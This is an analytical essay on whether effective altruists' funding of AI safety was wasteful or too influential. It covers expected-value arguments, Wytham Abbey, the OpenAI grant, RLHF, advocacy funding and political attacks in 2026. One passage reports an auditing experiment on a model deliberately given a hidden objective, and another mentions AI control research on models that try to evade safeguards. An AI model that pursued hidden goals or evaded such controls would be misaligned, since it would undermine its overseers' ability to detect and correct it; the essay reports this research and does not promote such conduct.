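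The blogger admits that all this might have happened anyway. Even so, a modest chance of doing harm greatly changes the calculation. Suppose a $100 million programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in 100,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by one in 500,000, and each life it is expected to save costs $6,250, slightly more than with bed nets. If the two chances were equal, the programme would have no expected benefit.

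### Tiny probabilities and hits-based giving

All these sums count only people alive now. Some people at the 2015 conference also counted everyone who might ever live. Bostrom has estimated that this could be up to 10^52 people if humanity spreads through space and learns to run minds on computers. They told Matthews that with so many lives at stake, even a tiny reduction in AI risk mattered more than global poverty.

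Matthews thought this logic could justify almost anything. In a passage reproduced in Ball (2021), *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*, a wizard offers to save humanity from extinction with a spell that costs $10. The wizard is almost certainly lying, but even an absurdly small chance that he is honest, multiplied by 10^52 lives, makes the $10 look like a bargain. This problem is known as Pascal's Mugging. A donor who reasons this way will give money to whoever describes the biggest catastrophe, with little need to look at the evidence.

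Matthews also objected that the probabilities were made up. Giving the Institute $1,000 might lower the risk by 10^-17, which would make it a brilliant donation, or by only 10^-66, which would make it a worthless one. He didn't believe anybody could tell which figure was right.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that nobody should ever use a number like 10^-66. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Alexander (2015) imagines a researcher who has won the lottery twice and who, in the year of a tied presidential election, encounters a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb in quick succession. Alexander puts the odds of all this at about 10^-65, which is ten times Matthews's smaller number.

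Alexander is right to rule out 10^-66, but that is not enough to justify a donation. Even if $1,000 lowered the risk by 10^-17, it would save people now alive at a cost of $12.5 billion each. To match bed nets, it would have to lower the risk by about 2 in 100 billion, and nothing in his argument shows that it does. Without a better estimate, the donor still has to count the vast future populations that made Matthews suspicious.

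The Institute's own leaders rejected the argument from tiny probabilities, as Karnofsky acknowledged in 2012, and thought the danger was large. A probability can be small for different reasons. The wizard's story is almost certainly false. Inspecting one aircraft may also have only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a crash, but plane crashes are real and inspections together prevent many of them. If AI is a serious danger, an AI safety grant looks more like the inspection. The comparison fails on evidence, because airlines have decades of crash records and AI safety funders have no past extinctions to study.

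Open Philanthropy had another answer, which it called hits-based giving. In a 2016 essay, it said it was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. It suspected that philanthropy resembles a business in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, still expects a few grants to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does.

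Hits-based giving is a reasonable way to fund research, but it only partly answers the objection. If ten unrelated projects each have a 10% chance of success, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will work. If each instead has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, the chance that any of them will is about one in 100,000. Hits-based giving can explain why a funder should pay for an experiment that will probably fail, but the funder must still show that a successful experiment would make extinction noticeably less likely.

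Funding projects that will probably fail also makes mistakes hard to spot. Ten projects with a 10% chance each will all fail 35% of the time, so a long run of failures is poor evidence that the funder chose badly. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, concedes that it is harder to learn from an approach in which failures are common. Success is also harder to see than it is with vaccines, because when a catastrophe doesn't happen, a funder can't observe whether its grants helped prevent it.

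### An abbey near Oxford

Critics' best-known example of waste is Wytham Abbey, a historic manor house. The Effective Ventures Foundation, a British charity that housed several of the movement's main projects, bought it in April 2022 as a venue for workshops and conferences. According to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026), the charity bought it with £17 million from Open Philanthropy. It sold the house in November 2025 for £5.95 million.

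The difference is about £11 million, or a little over $14 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is enough to save about 2,600 lives with bed nets. Not all of the difference was a loss on the property, because the house had cost a little under £15 million.

FTX's money influenced the decision to fund the abbey, although FTX did not pay for it. In a passage quoted under Effective Ventures' *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, Alexander Berger explains that FTX was then making huge commitments to the same causes. Money seemed abundant, so Open Philanthropy lowered its standard for grants. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy raised the standard again, the abbey no longer met it, and Open Philanthropy asked the charity to sell.

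Supporters of the purchase made a serious case that a permanent venue saves the cost of hiring one, and that some workshops would never have happened without it. But one forum commenter suggested that owning such a house might cost about $750,000 a year. With 20 retreats a year, that comes to $37,500 per retreat, while putting up 25 people in Oxford for four nights might cost about $20,000, though adding meeting rooms and meals would narrow the gap. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the project, later said that he had underestimated the cost of staff and maintenance, and that the abbey had hosted somewhat fewer excellent events than he had hoped.

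Some members thought the sale was the real waste. One argued that Open Philanthropy and the charity were selling at a bad time to protect their reputations, which effective altruists criticise other charities for doing. Daniel, who carried out Open Philanthropy's evaluation, disagreed. He found that the running costs alone clearly exceeded the events' value to the funder under its new standard, though not under its old one. He ranked bad publicity among his ten most important considerations, but not in the top three.

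Berger regrets the grant, mainly because he failed to foresee that an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and harm people who had nothing to do with it. He is less apologetic about the money, arguing that a funder whose expected budget suddenly halves ought to find some of its past grants too generous, or else it was being too cautious before. That is sensible as a general rule, but in this case the expected budget depended heavily on one cryptocurrency exchange, and the lower standard for grants made it easier to approve things that the movement's own members would enjoy.

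### Who the donations were for

Mollie Gleiberman applies this kind of suspicion to the whole movement in her dissertation, which Weiss-Blatt quotes at length in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. She distinguishes a public-facing EA, which is concerned with global poverty and directs donations to some of the world's poorest people, from a "core EA" concerned with AI and human extinction. In core EA, she argues, "the target recipients of donations" are effective altruists themselves, often privileged students at elite universities.

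Gleiberman says that early members might give up a holiday or a restaurant meal to buy more bed nets, but that core EA came to see such perks as essential to the productivity of its members, who it believed were protecting the entire future of humanity.

Part of this criticism would apply to any research charity. A cancer charity pays scientists, and nobody concludes that it exists to help them. The criticism of perks is harder to answer. If a researcher's work might save billions of lives, almost any expense that makes the researcher slightly more productive will pass an expected-value test, and nobody can check the result, whereas a charity that buys bed nets can at least count them. Matthews raised a similar worry in 2015 about charities that mainly promote other charities. He wrote that this approach, taken too far, produces a movement that is very good at expanding itself and not necessarily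 good at helping anyone.

Weiss-Blatt goes further and says that the founders planned from the start to lure people in with appeals about poverty and then convert them to the cause of AI. Some of her evidence is awkward for the movement. In 2011, an influential member told a high-school student on a forum that one of the movement's careers groups was right to talk about "lives saved" in public and discuss the risk of extinction with "hardcore members". Other members later complained that they felt misled.

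It is much harder to believe that this was planned from the start. Karnofsky, who went on to run the movement's largest funder, was for years sceptical of the supposed secret agenda and published his objections at length. MacAskill wrote on a public forum in 2012 that people who began with global poverty often came to care more about extinction. By 2019 a guide for members recommended mentioning a range of causes so that newcomers would not feel tricked. Donations to the Against Malaria Foundation did pay for bed nets. If anyone was misled, it was mostly recruits choosing a career, which is a serious complaint but not evidence that donations were wasted.

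Progress in AI doesn't settle whether spending such as the purchase of a country house was good value. But the roughly $14 million lost on the abbey is less than 3% of what EA-linked funders gave to AI work in 2025. Salaries and fellowships for people in the movement cost far more, and whether that money was wasted depends on what their work produced.

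## What has the money achieved by the funders' own aims?

Funders of AI safety want to lower the risk from advanced AI. Their money has helped create a research field, organisations that test AI models, and a supply of trained people for government institutes to hire. Nobody has shown how much this has lowered the risk, if at all, and some of the same people and money probably helped AI advance faster.

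### Scott Alexander's list

In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which included two people linked to effective altruism (EA), fired chief executive Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Critics complained that the movement did nothing but cause trouble in boardrooms. Alexander responded in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* with a list of its achievements, eleven of them about AI. He counted anything EA had paid for or done, and admitted to blurring EA with neighbouring groups that worry about AI, so grants paid for only some of the eleven. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Open Philanthropy had given the field about $330 million by 2023.

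| Kind of achievement | Alexander's item | Later events and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical result | Training AI with human feedback | Companies use it widely; critics say it sped up AI |
| Technical result | Training with AI feedback, and the foundations of interpretability | Work continues; its effect on risk is in dispute |
| Institution | The field of AI safety | Much larger now |
| Institution | A safety team at OpenAI with 20% of the company's resources | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
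| Institution | Outside tests of AI models by ARC Evals | The tester, now called METR, still operates; companies' voluntary commitments have weakened |
| Institution | Anthropic, then worth $30 billion | Worth $380 billion by February 2026; critics say it intensified the race |
| Institution | Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce | Survives as the AI Security Institute |
| Power or attention | Two seats on OpenAI's board | Both occupants left in November 2023 |
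| Power or attention | Influence over AI legislation | Trump administration officials now attack the movement |
| Power or attention | Help with President Biden's executive order on AI | President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025 |
| Power or attention | A poll in which 70% of US voters called extinction risk from AI a global priority | The poll does not show who persuaded them |

The promise about OpenAI's resources was weaker than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, excluding any it acquired later. If its computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, roughly the trend for training leading models, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of the total by 2027. Voluntary promises have also weakened elsewhere. *Have we already lost?* (2026) points out that even Anthropic, a pioneer of written safety policies, has made its policy substantially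 less strict.

The gains that depended on a board seat, a president or one company's promise mostly disappeared within about a year. METR and the British institute have lasted better. But Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says government testing bodies still need outside expertise even to do their basic job. It made five grants in the first half of 2026 to strengthen these bodies and make them harder to dismantle.

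### Safer AI or a more powerful movement?

One commenter on the EA Forum judged eight of the eleven items to be mainly about power. The eight include all five institutions in the table. The commenter thought the list gave a good picture of EA's success as a social movement but a poor one of whether AI had become safer.

Another member replied that founding a field is different from holding power in it. Karl Marx founded communism and won many people over, but he is dead and can't hold an influential position now. The scientists who came to worry about AI endorsed a claim about the technology, but most never endorsed effective altruism. The first commenter answered that people often endorse a movement along with its ideas. Anyone who feared that EA might do harm as communism did would put much of Alexander's AI section in the "concern" column.

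The reply is right about the field of AI safety, which could outlive the movement. But the objection still holds for the list as a whole, because an institution is only a means to safety. A testing body, for example, lowers the risk only if its tests find something dangerous and somebody acts on the result.

One sceptic, commenting on Matthews's retraction, accepted that the movement had been right about the speed of AI progress but doubted that its safety research had changed anything. The sceptic thought companies would have studied interpretability anyway, because they want reliable products and their customers don't want a black box.

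A defender cited an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could study the model's inner workings and training data, and they succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, as an outside tester usually would, and it failed. A sceptic compared this to killing cancer cells in a petri dish, because the researchers had planted the fault and the successful teams could search the data that caused it.

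The experiment is decent evidence that interpretability tools can find a planted fault, but much weaker evidence that philanthropy made a difference, because AI companies now do much of this research at their own expense. Donors have a better claim to credit for Redwood Research's early work on AI control, which designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get round them. Another defender in the same discussion suspected that this work would not have happened without Redwood, but didn't try to prove it. The commenter reasonably explained the lack of proof by noting that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

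### The $30 million for OpenAI

OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy for money to do safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a bigger proposal, which it explains in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). OpenAI, then a nonprofit, would get $10 million a year for three years to spend as it chose. Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

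Open Philanthropy's main reason for the grant was the partnership with OpenAI. It thought that if AI that could transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were its technical advisers, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

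Some people objected to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI immediately. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the public approval of a safety funder more than the money. Later critics worried about the money too. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was around $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that.

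Moskovitz, who funded the grant, replied in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* that there was an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started without it. The company would most likely have raised its next round sooner, and perhaps become a for-profit sooner, or its other backers, who had pledged up to $1 billion, might have given more.

His critic compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract big investors. Thirty extra draws would give a company with no other money a 26% chance of success. They would raise the chance from 63% to 73% for a company that could already afford 100 draws, and from 95% to 96% for one that could afford 300. The effect of the grant therefore depends on how much other money OpenAI could have obtained. Moskovitz rejected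 the comparison. He had sat on the board of another AI laboratory, Vicarious, and had seen investors fund it because they liked the story and some smaller milestones.

Moskovitz makes a good case that the grant did not create OpenAI. But if the company hardly needed the money, the board seat was nearly all the grant could buy. Moskovitz said Karnofsky used the seat to keep safety and governance on the agenda, but conceded that a director's influence is hard to establish. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, later took the seat. She was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, and she left the board when he returned.

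The funder paid $30 million for a say in OpenAI's governance and had lost that say by the end of 2023. One defender of the grant argues that this outcome was not obvious beforehand, since traders on prediction markets had thought Altman might really stay away. That is a fair defence of the decision made in 2017.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The other main accusation of speeding up AI concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the model for giving the kind they prefer. OpenAI's safety team wrote the original paper in 2017. By Alexander's count, at least two of its six authors were effective altruists, including the lead author, Christiano. He recruited volunteers from the movement to give the feedback. Alexander calls the method "widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT", but people who think ChatGPT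 started a dangerous race see that contribution as a harm.

Christiano (2023) defends the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought that researchers had to try the simple solution before they could study how it fails. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to had considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also argues that holding back useful methods would only have led to a faster, more abrupt jump later.

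Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that provides websites and venues for people worried about AI, thought the effect was far larger. He estimated that ChatGPT did as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed most of that effect to human feedback. He also doubted that somebody else would soon have done the same. GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, had been available for well over a year, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, was the only other leading company that had built its own system for human feedback.

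Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because it was a chatbot anyone could use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect, and the public would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought the ChatGPT team would have used human feedback, or something equally good, without his earlier work.

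His reply makes the $10 billion estimate look far too high, since Habryka treats an event that was likely to happen soon as if it might never have happened. But the same argument also removes much of the credit for human feedback. If other methods would have produced nearly the same chatbot, human feedback was not the breakthrough Alexander describes, and its main remaining achievement is the head start it gave to later safety research. Habryka recalled safety researchers saying before ChatGPT that nobody else was likely to do this work. Researchers who use that argument to claim the benefits should also accept it when counting the harms.

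### Early support for Anthropic

Anthropic's first investors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and several EA organisations, according to Alexander. They bought shares rather than making grants, but many had the same aim as the grantmakers. The movement also helped an older company, DeepMind, find its first investor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who then invested.

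Campos and Schiff describe a community split over such companies. One side thinks they take the risks much more seriously than rivals such as Meta, so it is better to have them in the lead. The other side holds them mainly responsible for the acceleration and doubts that their safety research makes up for it. Lightcone shut down one of its main programmes, partly out of concern that it might have been helping AI to advance.

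It is unclear what would have happened without Anthropic. Its founders came from OpenAI, where many of them would probably have kept building models, so the company did not add all of its researchers to the race. But it did add a competitor, and competitors put pressure on one another to release products. Participants in a forum discussion of the movement's record reasonably concluded that people who blame EA for everything its former members built should also credit it with everything those members did for safety, including making the danger respectable to talk about. Even on that broad accounting, they disagreed. Without giving figures, one thought the world would be worse off without the movement, and another found it plausible that building up the field had done far more harm than good.

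### Did funders neglect advocacy?

Some members think the money went to the wrong kind of work. Their main example of work that was underfunded is the Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress for mandatory audits of the most advanced AI models. Its draft bill would have let a small government office block the release of a model whose audit looked inadequate. In May 2025 the executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations on the EA Forum. The group needed $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten and had about $150,000 left, roughly one month's costs. It didn't raise enough, so it stopped most of its work in June and laid off most of its staff.

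Green-Lowe reported 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, 20 events and 46 appearances in the news. Three offices accepted the Center's edits to their bills, in one case to give a safety office more power. The Center endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only listed supporter of one that would have spent $5 million on stopping terrorists from ordering dangerous DNA by post. None of the bills it edited passed, so those edits didn't make AI safer. Green-Lowe fairly blames an unusually unproductive Congress.

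Eight funders had turned the Center down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and Scott Alexander. A year earlier, donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. None of the eight funders gave Green-Lowe a specific criticism. Some had more promising options, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to promote AI safety, and some had heard from others that the Center was a poor investment.

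He concluded that the movement spends too much on research and too little on persuading lawmakers. In later posts he counted three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and argued that grantmakers without written scoring criteria tend to fund people like themselves. A former colleague estimated that direct advocacy receives about $20 million a year out of a guessed total of $800 million, or 2.5%, but thought the true share might be anywhere from 1% to 15%.

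There are several problems with using the Center's closure as proof. The same colleague says that the Center hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members early. People who knew the funders told him that these failings mattered more than any dislike of advocacy. Open Philanthropy had meanwhile made large grants to another group that lobbies Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation, including money for its 501(c)(4), according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. Funders also had reasons for caution, because bad advocacy can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help to pass a poor law that is hard to repeal, whereas a bad research paper usually just wastes money. Many foundations also cannot easily give to a 501(c)(4).

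Some commenters suspected that funders with stakes in AI companies avoid funding groups that might slow those companies down. Tallinn does not fit that theory well, because he invested early in Anthropic and also helped fund the Center.

Green-Lowe has a stronger complaint that nobody told him what success would look like. An organisation can't aim for a target that its funders don't share, and outsiders can't tell whether the funders were right to refuse funding. The shortage of money for advocacy has since eased, at least for some groups. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action would have funded the Center for AI Policy for 25 years.

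### What outside evaluators can measure

GiveWell gives donors a rough estimate of the cost of saving a life with bed nets. Trazzi (September 2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone published similar estimates for AI safety charities. The answer was essentially no, apart from some rough models by the forecaster Nuño Sempere in 2021. One person replied that an evaluator would have to make up the most important inputs, and that changing them would radically change the result.

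Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell and then on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, added that the field moves too fast for long studies. One study that GiveWell relies on took eight years, while a line of AI research can go out of fashion in a few. Longview does make cost-effectiveness estimates, but mainly for donors giving more than $100,000 a year. A staff member at Manifund, a crowdfunding site for such projects, suggested that the big grantmakers keep their analyses private because publishing them would invite criticism and they will get their money either way.

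Manifund's own attempt, *GiveWell for AI safety*, shows how little an outsider can do in about 20 hours. It sorted more than 50 organisations by how they hoped to reduce the risk, and identified 13 nonprofits working on ways to make very advanced systems safe. Six were openly seeking donations, and the author was "pretty unsure" how to rank them. Established advisers aren't always better informed. Giving What We Can supports the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, but says it has no information about the institute's cost-effectiveness beyond the importance of its subject and its reasonably promising approach.

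Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) reviews many more charities individually in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. He is only partly an outsider, because he advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants. He tells large donors to do their own research as well.

The most quantitative comparison dates from August 2026. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes how FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, assessed 18 funding requests. For each request, its AI system estimated the chance that an outside body would make serious, documented use of the project's work by the end of 2028. It made separate estimates for the donor giving nothing, part of the money or all of it. The gap between the estimates for no funding and full funding is the difference the donor makes, after allowing for other donors who might step in.

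| Group | Outcome | Full request | Chance with no grant | Chance with full grant | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians in G7 countries outside the US back its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | $56,000 |
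| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or safety institutes use its tools in official tests | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | $196,000 |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents rely on its new research | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | $322,000 |

Tarbell shows why the difference matters. It will probably succeed by this standard, but it would probably succeed without the donor too, so the grant adds only three percentage points to its chance of success. ControlAI has the largest gain of the 18, at 31 points. The last column divides the request by the gain. By that measure, AI Safety Camp is well ahead of ControlAI, and Forethought looks 64 times as expensive as the camp.

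That ranking would be a poor guide to giving, because the outcomes are so different. Two government documents that change a country's AI policy could matter far more than two small safety groups adopting a student's project. The forecaster also never contacted the applicants, and FutureSearch warns that the forecaster may miss faults that barely affect the forecast. The FutureSearch employee who wrote up the results chose to measure uptake because impact was too hard to measure. These forecasts therefore count a parliamentarian's signature as a success even if no law follows, and an AI company's use of a safety tool as a success even if the company uses it only once.

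## When and why did the charge change from waste to influence?

The complaint that effective altruists have too much power over AI became common in November 2023, when directors with ties to the movement helped dismiss Sam Altman from OpenAI. By 2025 David Sacks had turned it into a theory about paid propaganda, and in September 2026 the Pentagon used the movement's name as an insult. Few of those who complained about influence had ever objected to wasted money. The best-known early critics of waste, Holden Karnofsky and Dylan Matthews, have both since worked for the movement's largest funder, and critics with different politics and interests have replaced them.

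### The fight over OpenAI

During 2023 Politico reported on AI advisers in Congress whose salaries came from the movement's funders, but the crisis at OpenAI reached a much larger audience. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!" within two days of Sam Altman's dismissal. The term is short for effective accelerationism, whose name plays on effective altruism and whose followers want AI built as fast as possible. *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) compared the affair to the collapse of FTX a year earlier. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*.

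Some of these critics thought the movement had too much power, and others thought it used its power badly. Semafor's reporters wrote that its followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". According to a reply called *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, they counted three of OpenAI's six directors as having deep ties to the movement. Scott Alexander counted two. Even three directors could not have outvoted the other three, so at least one of the others must have agreed to remove Altman.

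Altman returned within days. The subheading of McMillan and Seetharaman's Wall Street Journal report, *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (2023), was about right in saying that the firing showed the movement's influence and the return "marked its limits". In Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), Jaan Tallinn, one of the movement's main donors, said the crisis showed how fragile such voluntary arrangements were and that the world should not rely on them.

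The older complaint about waste persisted. A month later, Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) still urged the movement to return to humanism. But effective altruists no longer looked like eccentrics wasting their own money now that their movement could help remove the head of the best-known AI company.

### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, added a theory about where the power came from. He first spoke of an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex", which *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode of the All-In Podcast* describes as one of his regular themes. By November 2025, when Roytburg reported on his claims, Sacks had shortened the phrase to "Doomer Industrial Complex". It echoes President Eisenhower's warning about a "military-industrial complex" and implies a network of people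 who gain from keeping the public afraid.

In Sacks's account, rich donors pay for the fear and companies such as Anthropic make use of it. Futrelle (2026) reports in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that Sacks thinks these companies talk about safety so that the coming rules will hurt their competitors. Sacks has also called the whole effort "a massive power grab by the bureaucratic state and globalist institutions". Breitbart News and the New York Post took up the theory, and in May 2026 a Breitbart columnist wrote that the movement was the real existential risk.

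Other conservatives objected to the philosophy more than to the lobbying. A Compact magazine essay that Pirate Wires (2026) republished in July argues that effective altruists care equally about everyone everywhere, and so would end up "dissolving America in the name of humanity". It says six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave away $1.25 billion in 2025. This figure is close to what EA-linked funders gave to all causes, and more than twice the roughly $525 million they gave to AI work.

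### The administration's attacks in 2026

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, attacked the movement by name in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop all its restrictions. On 27 February Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to strong-arm the military, in a statement reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026). He also mocked its "defective altruism". Breaking Defense reports that Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". The Pentagon's research chief called Dario Amodei a liar with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

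Hegseth was arguing about a contract and whether a supplier may tell the military how to use its product. He did not mention grants, think tanks or AI laws. But Nolan and Forlini quote him beside remarks other officials made in September, which makes it all look like part of one campaign.

The September attacks followed a run of public warnings about AI. On 11 September, Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reported the Pentagon's reply to one of them. Amodei then spoke of the need to "pace" AI development, and shares in chipmakers and other companies that depend on new data centres fell sharply. On 14 September, Trump responded with a series of posts alleging a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that he grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation and climate change, and wrote that the only guardrail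 AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump blamed Democrats and company leaders but did not mention effective altruism in the posts that Basu and Futrelle quote. The Defense Department did mention it that week, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X with a photograph of Trump raising his fist. Its research chief, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

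Trump and Sacks gave different accounts. Trump asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. Sacks had already argued that the rules would cripple their rivals instead. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" timed for the election season, while Trump treated them as another hoax against him.

### Critics on the left

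Critics on the left had been saying for years that the money did harm. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google fired after she helped write a paper on the dangers of large language models, made this case in late 2022, just after FTX collapsed. She argued that donations made in the name of AI safety had set off a race to build ever larger models, which spread disinformation and reinforced stereotypes. As an example of money steering research, she cited a safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference that offered $100,000 in prizes for the best papers and had FTX's charitable fund as a sponsor. She had seen no prize money close to that amount in any other discipline.

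Part of Gebru's evidence is weak. She counts OpenAI as a product of the movement largely because Elon Musk and Peter Thiel helped found it and had each spoken at one of the movement's conferences. Her point about Anthropic is stronger, because several of the movement's main donors were early investors in the company.

The philosopher Émile Torres is one of the few critics who changed sides. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres recalls a colleague saying in 2019 that "Effective Altruism is the devil". Torres strongly disagreed, but more or less accepted it a few months later. Much of the article concerns the private jets, luxury homes and false modesty of people around Bankman-Fried, which are a reason to distrust some of the movement's leaders but little evidence of what the AI grants did. Torres also warns that Anthropic's public share sale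 will bring the movement billions of dollars.

AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, which cites sources as recent as August 2025, makes a more careful argument. Müller and Spielkamp object to longtermists' expected-value calculations because, once a donor accepts one, no violation of anyone's rights today can outweigh the chance of extinction. *Effective obfuscation*, an essay critical of the movement, similarly objects to reducing complicated goals to equations.

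Müller and Spielkamp also think that worrying about extinction is convenient for AI companies. The companies keep their profits if AI stays under control, and profits won't matter if everyone is dead, whereas rules against discrimination or manipulation would cost them money now. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) goes further and treats the warnings as advertising, because a machine that could kill everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment.

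The fall in share prices after Amodei's remarks counts against the advertising theory. Investors evidently thought a warning might slow building, which would cost the industry a lot. But a few days of falling prices do not show how a decade of such talk affected investment, and the theory may fit earlier years better than 2026.

The politics had also changed quickly. Müller and Spielkamp wrote that longtermism and effective altruism had attracted powerful supporters partly because they suited Silicon Valley's political allies, "especially from the current US administration". By September 2026, officials in that administration were calling effective altruism un-American.

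### New critics or changed minds?

The table lists twelve critics in the order of the statements discussed here. "Harm" means the critic thinks the money made AI or the debate about it worse, whether or not the money changed any law.

| Critic | Date | Charge | Political position | Change of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | 2012 | Waste: a weak organisation with an implausible plan | Philanthropist, no party line | Became a leading funder |
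| Dylan Matthews | 2015 | Waste: invented probabilities, neglect of the poor | Left-of-centre journalist | Retracted the charge in 2026 |
| Timnit Gebru | 2022 | Harm: a race to build unsafe models | Left | None known |
| Vinod Khosla | 2023 | Influence: ideology in OpenAI's boardroom | Investor in OpenAI | None known |
| David Sacks | 2025 | Influence: paid propaganda for regulation | Right, adviser to Trump | None; the same theme for years |
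| AlgorithmWatch | 2025 or later | Harm: attention drawn away from present injustice | Rights campaigners | None known |
| Pete Hegseth | February 2026 | Influence: pressure on the military | Right, Trump's cabinet | None known |
| Donald Trump | September 2026 | Influence: a conspiracy against AI, with no mention of EA | Right, president | None known |
| Emil Michael | September 2026 | Influence: a dystopian ideology behind AI safety | Right, Pentagon official | None known |
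| Émile Torres | September 2026 | Harm: a dangerous movement about to become richer | Left | Rejected this view until about 2019 |
| Faine Greenwood | September 2026 | Waste and influence | Critic of Trump and AI companies | None known |
| Nirit Weiss-Blatt | October 2026 | Influence: authoritarian proposals | Technology scholar, no party line | Same target, new emphasis |

Nobody in the table first called the money wasted and later called it too powerful. Weiss-Blatt comes closest. She used to stress how the movement recruited students, while *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (2026) focuses on proposals for mass surveillance of AI researchers. But she was already calling the movement "top down" in 2025, so she extended her old argument more than she replaced it.

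The later critics also have different backgrounds from the earlier ones. Karnofsky and Matthews shared the movement's wish to do as much good as possible and thought the spending on AI failed by that standard. Most of those who now complain about influence are officials or investors who want AI built quickly. Because the two groups are mostly different people, it would be unfair to accuse the critics of switching stories, though the twelve prominent people considered here do not represent public opinion, and anyone who quietly changed their mind would be missing.

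### Why the charge changed

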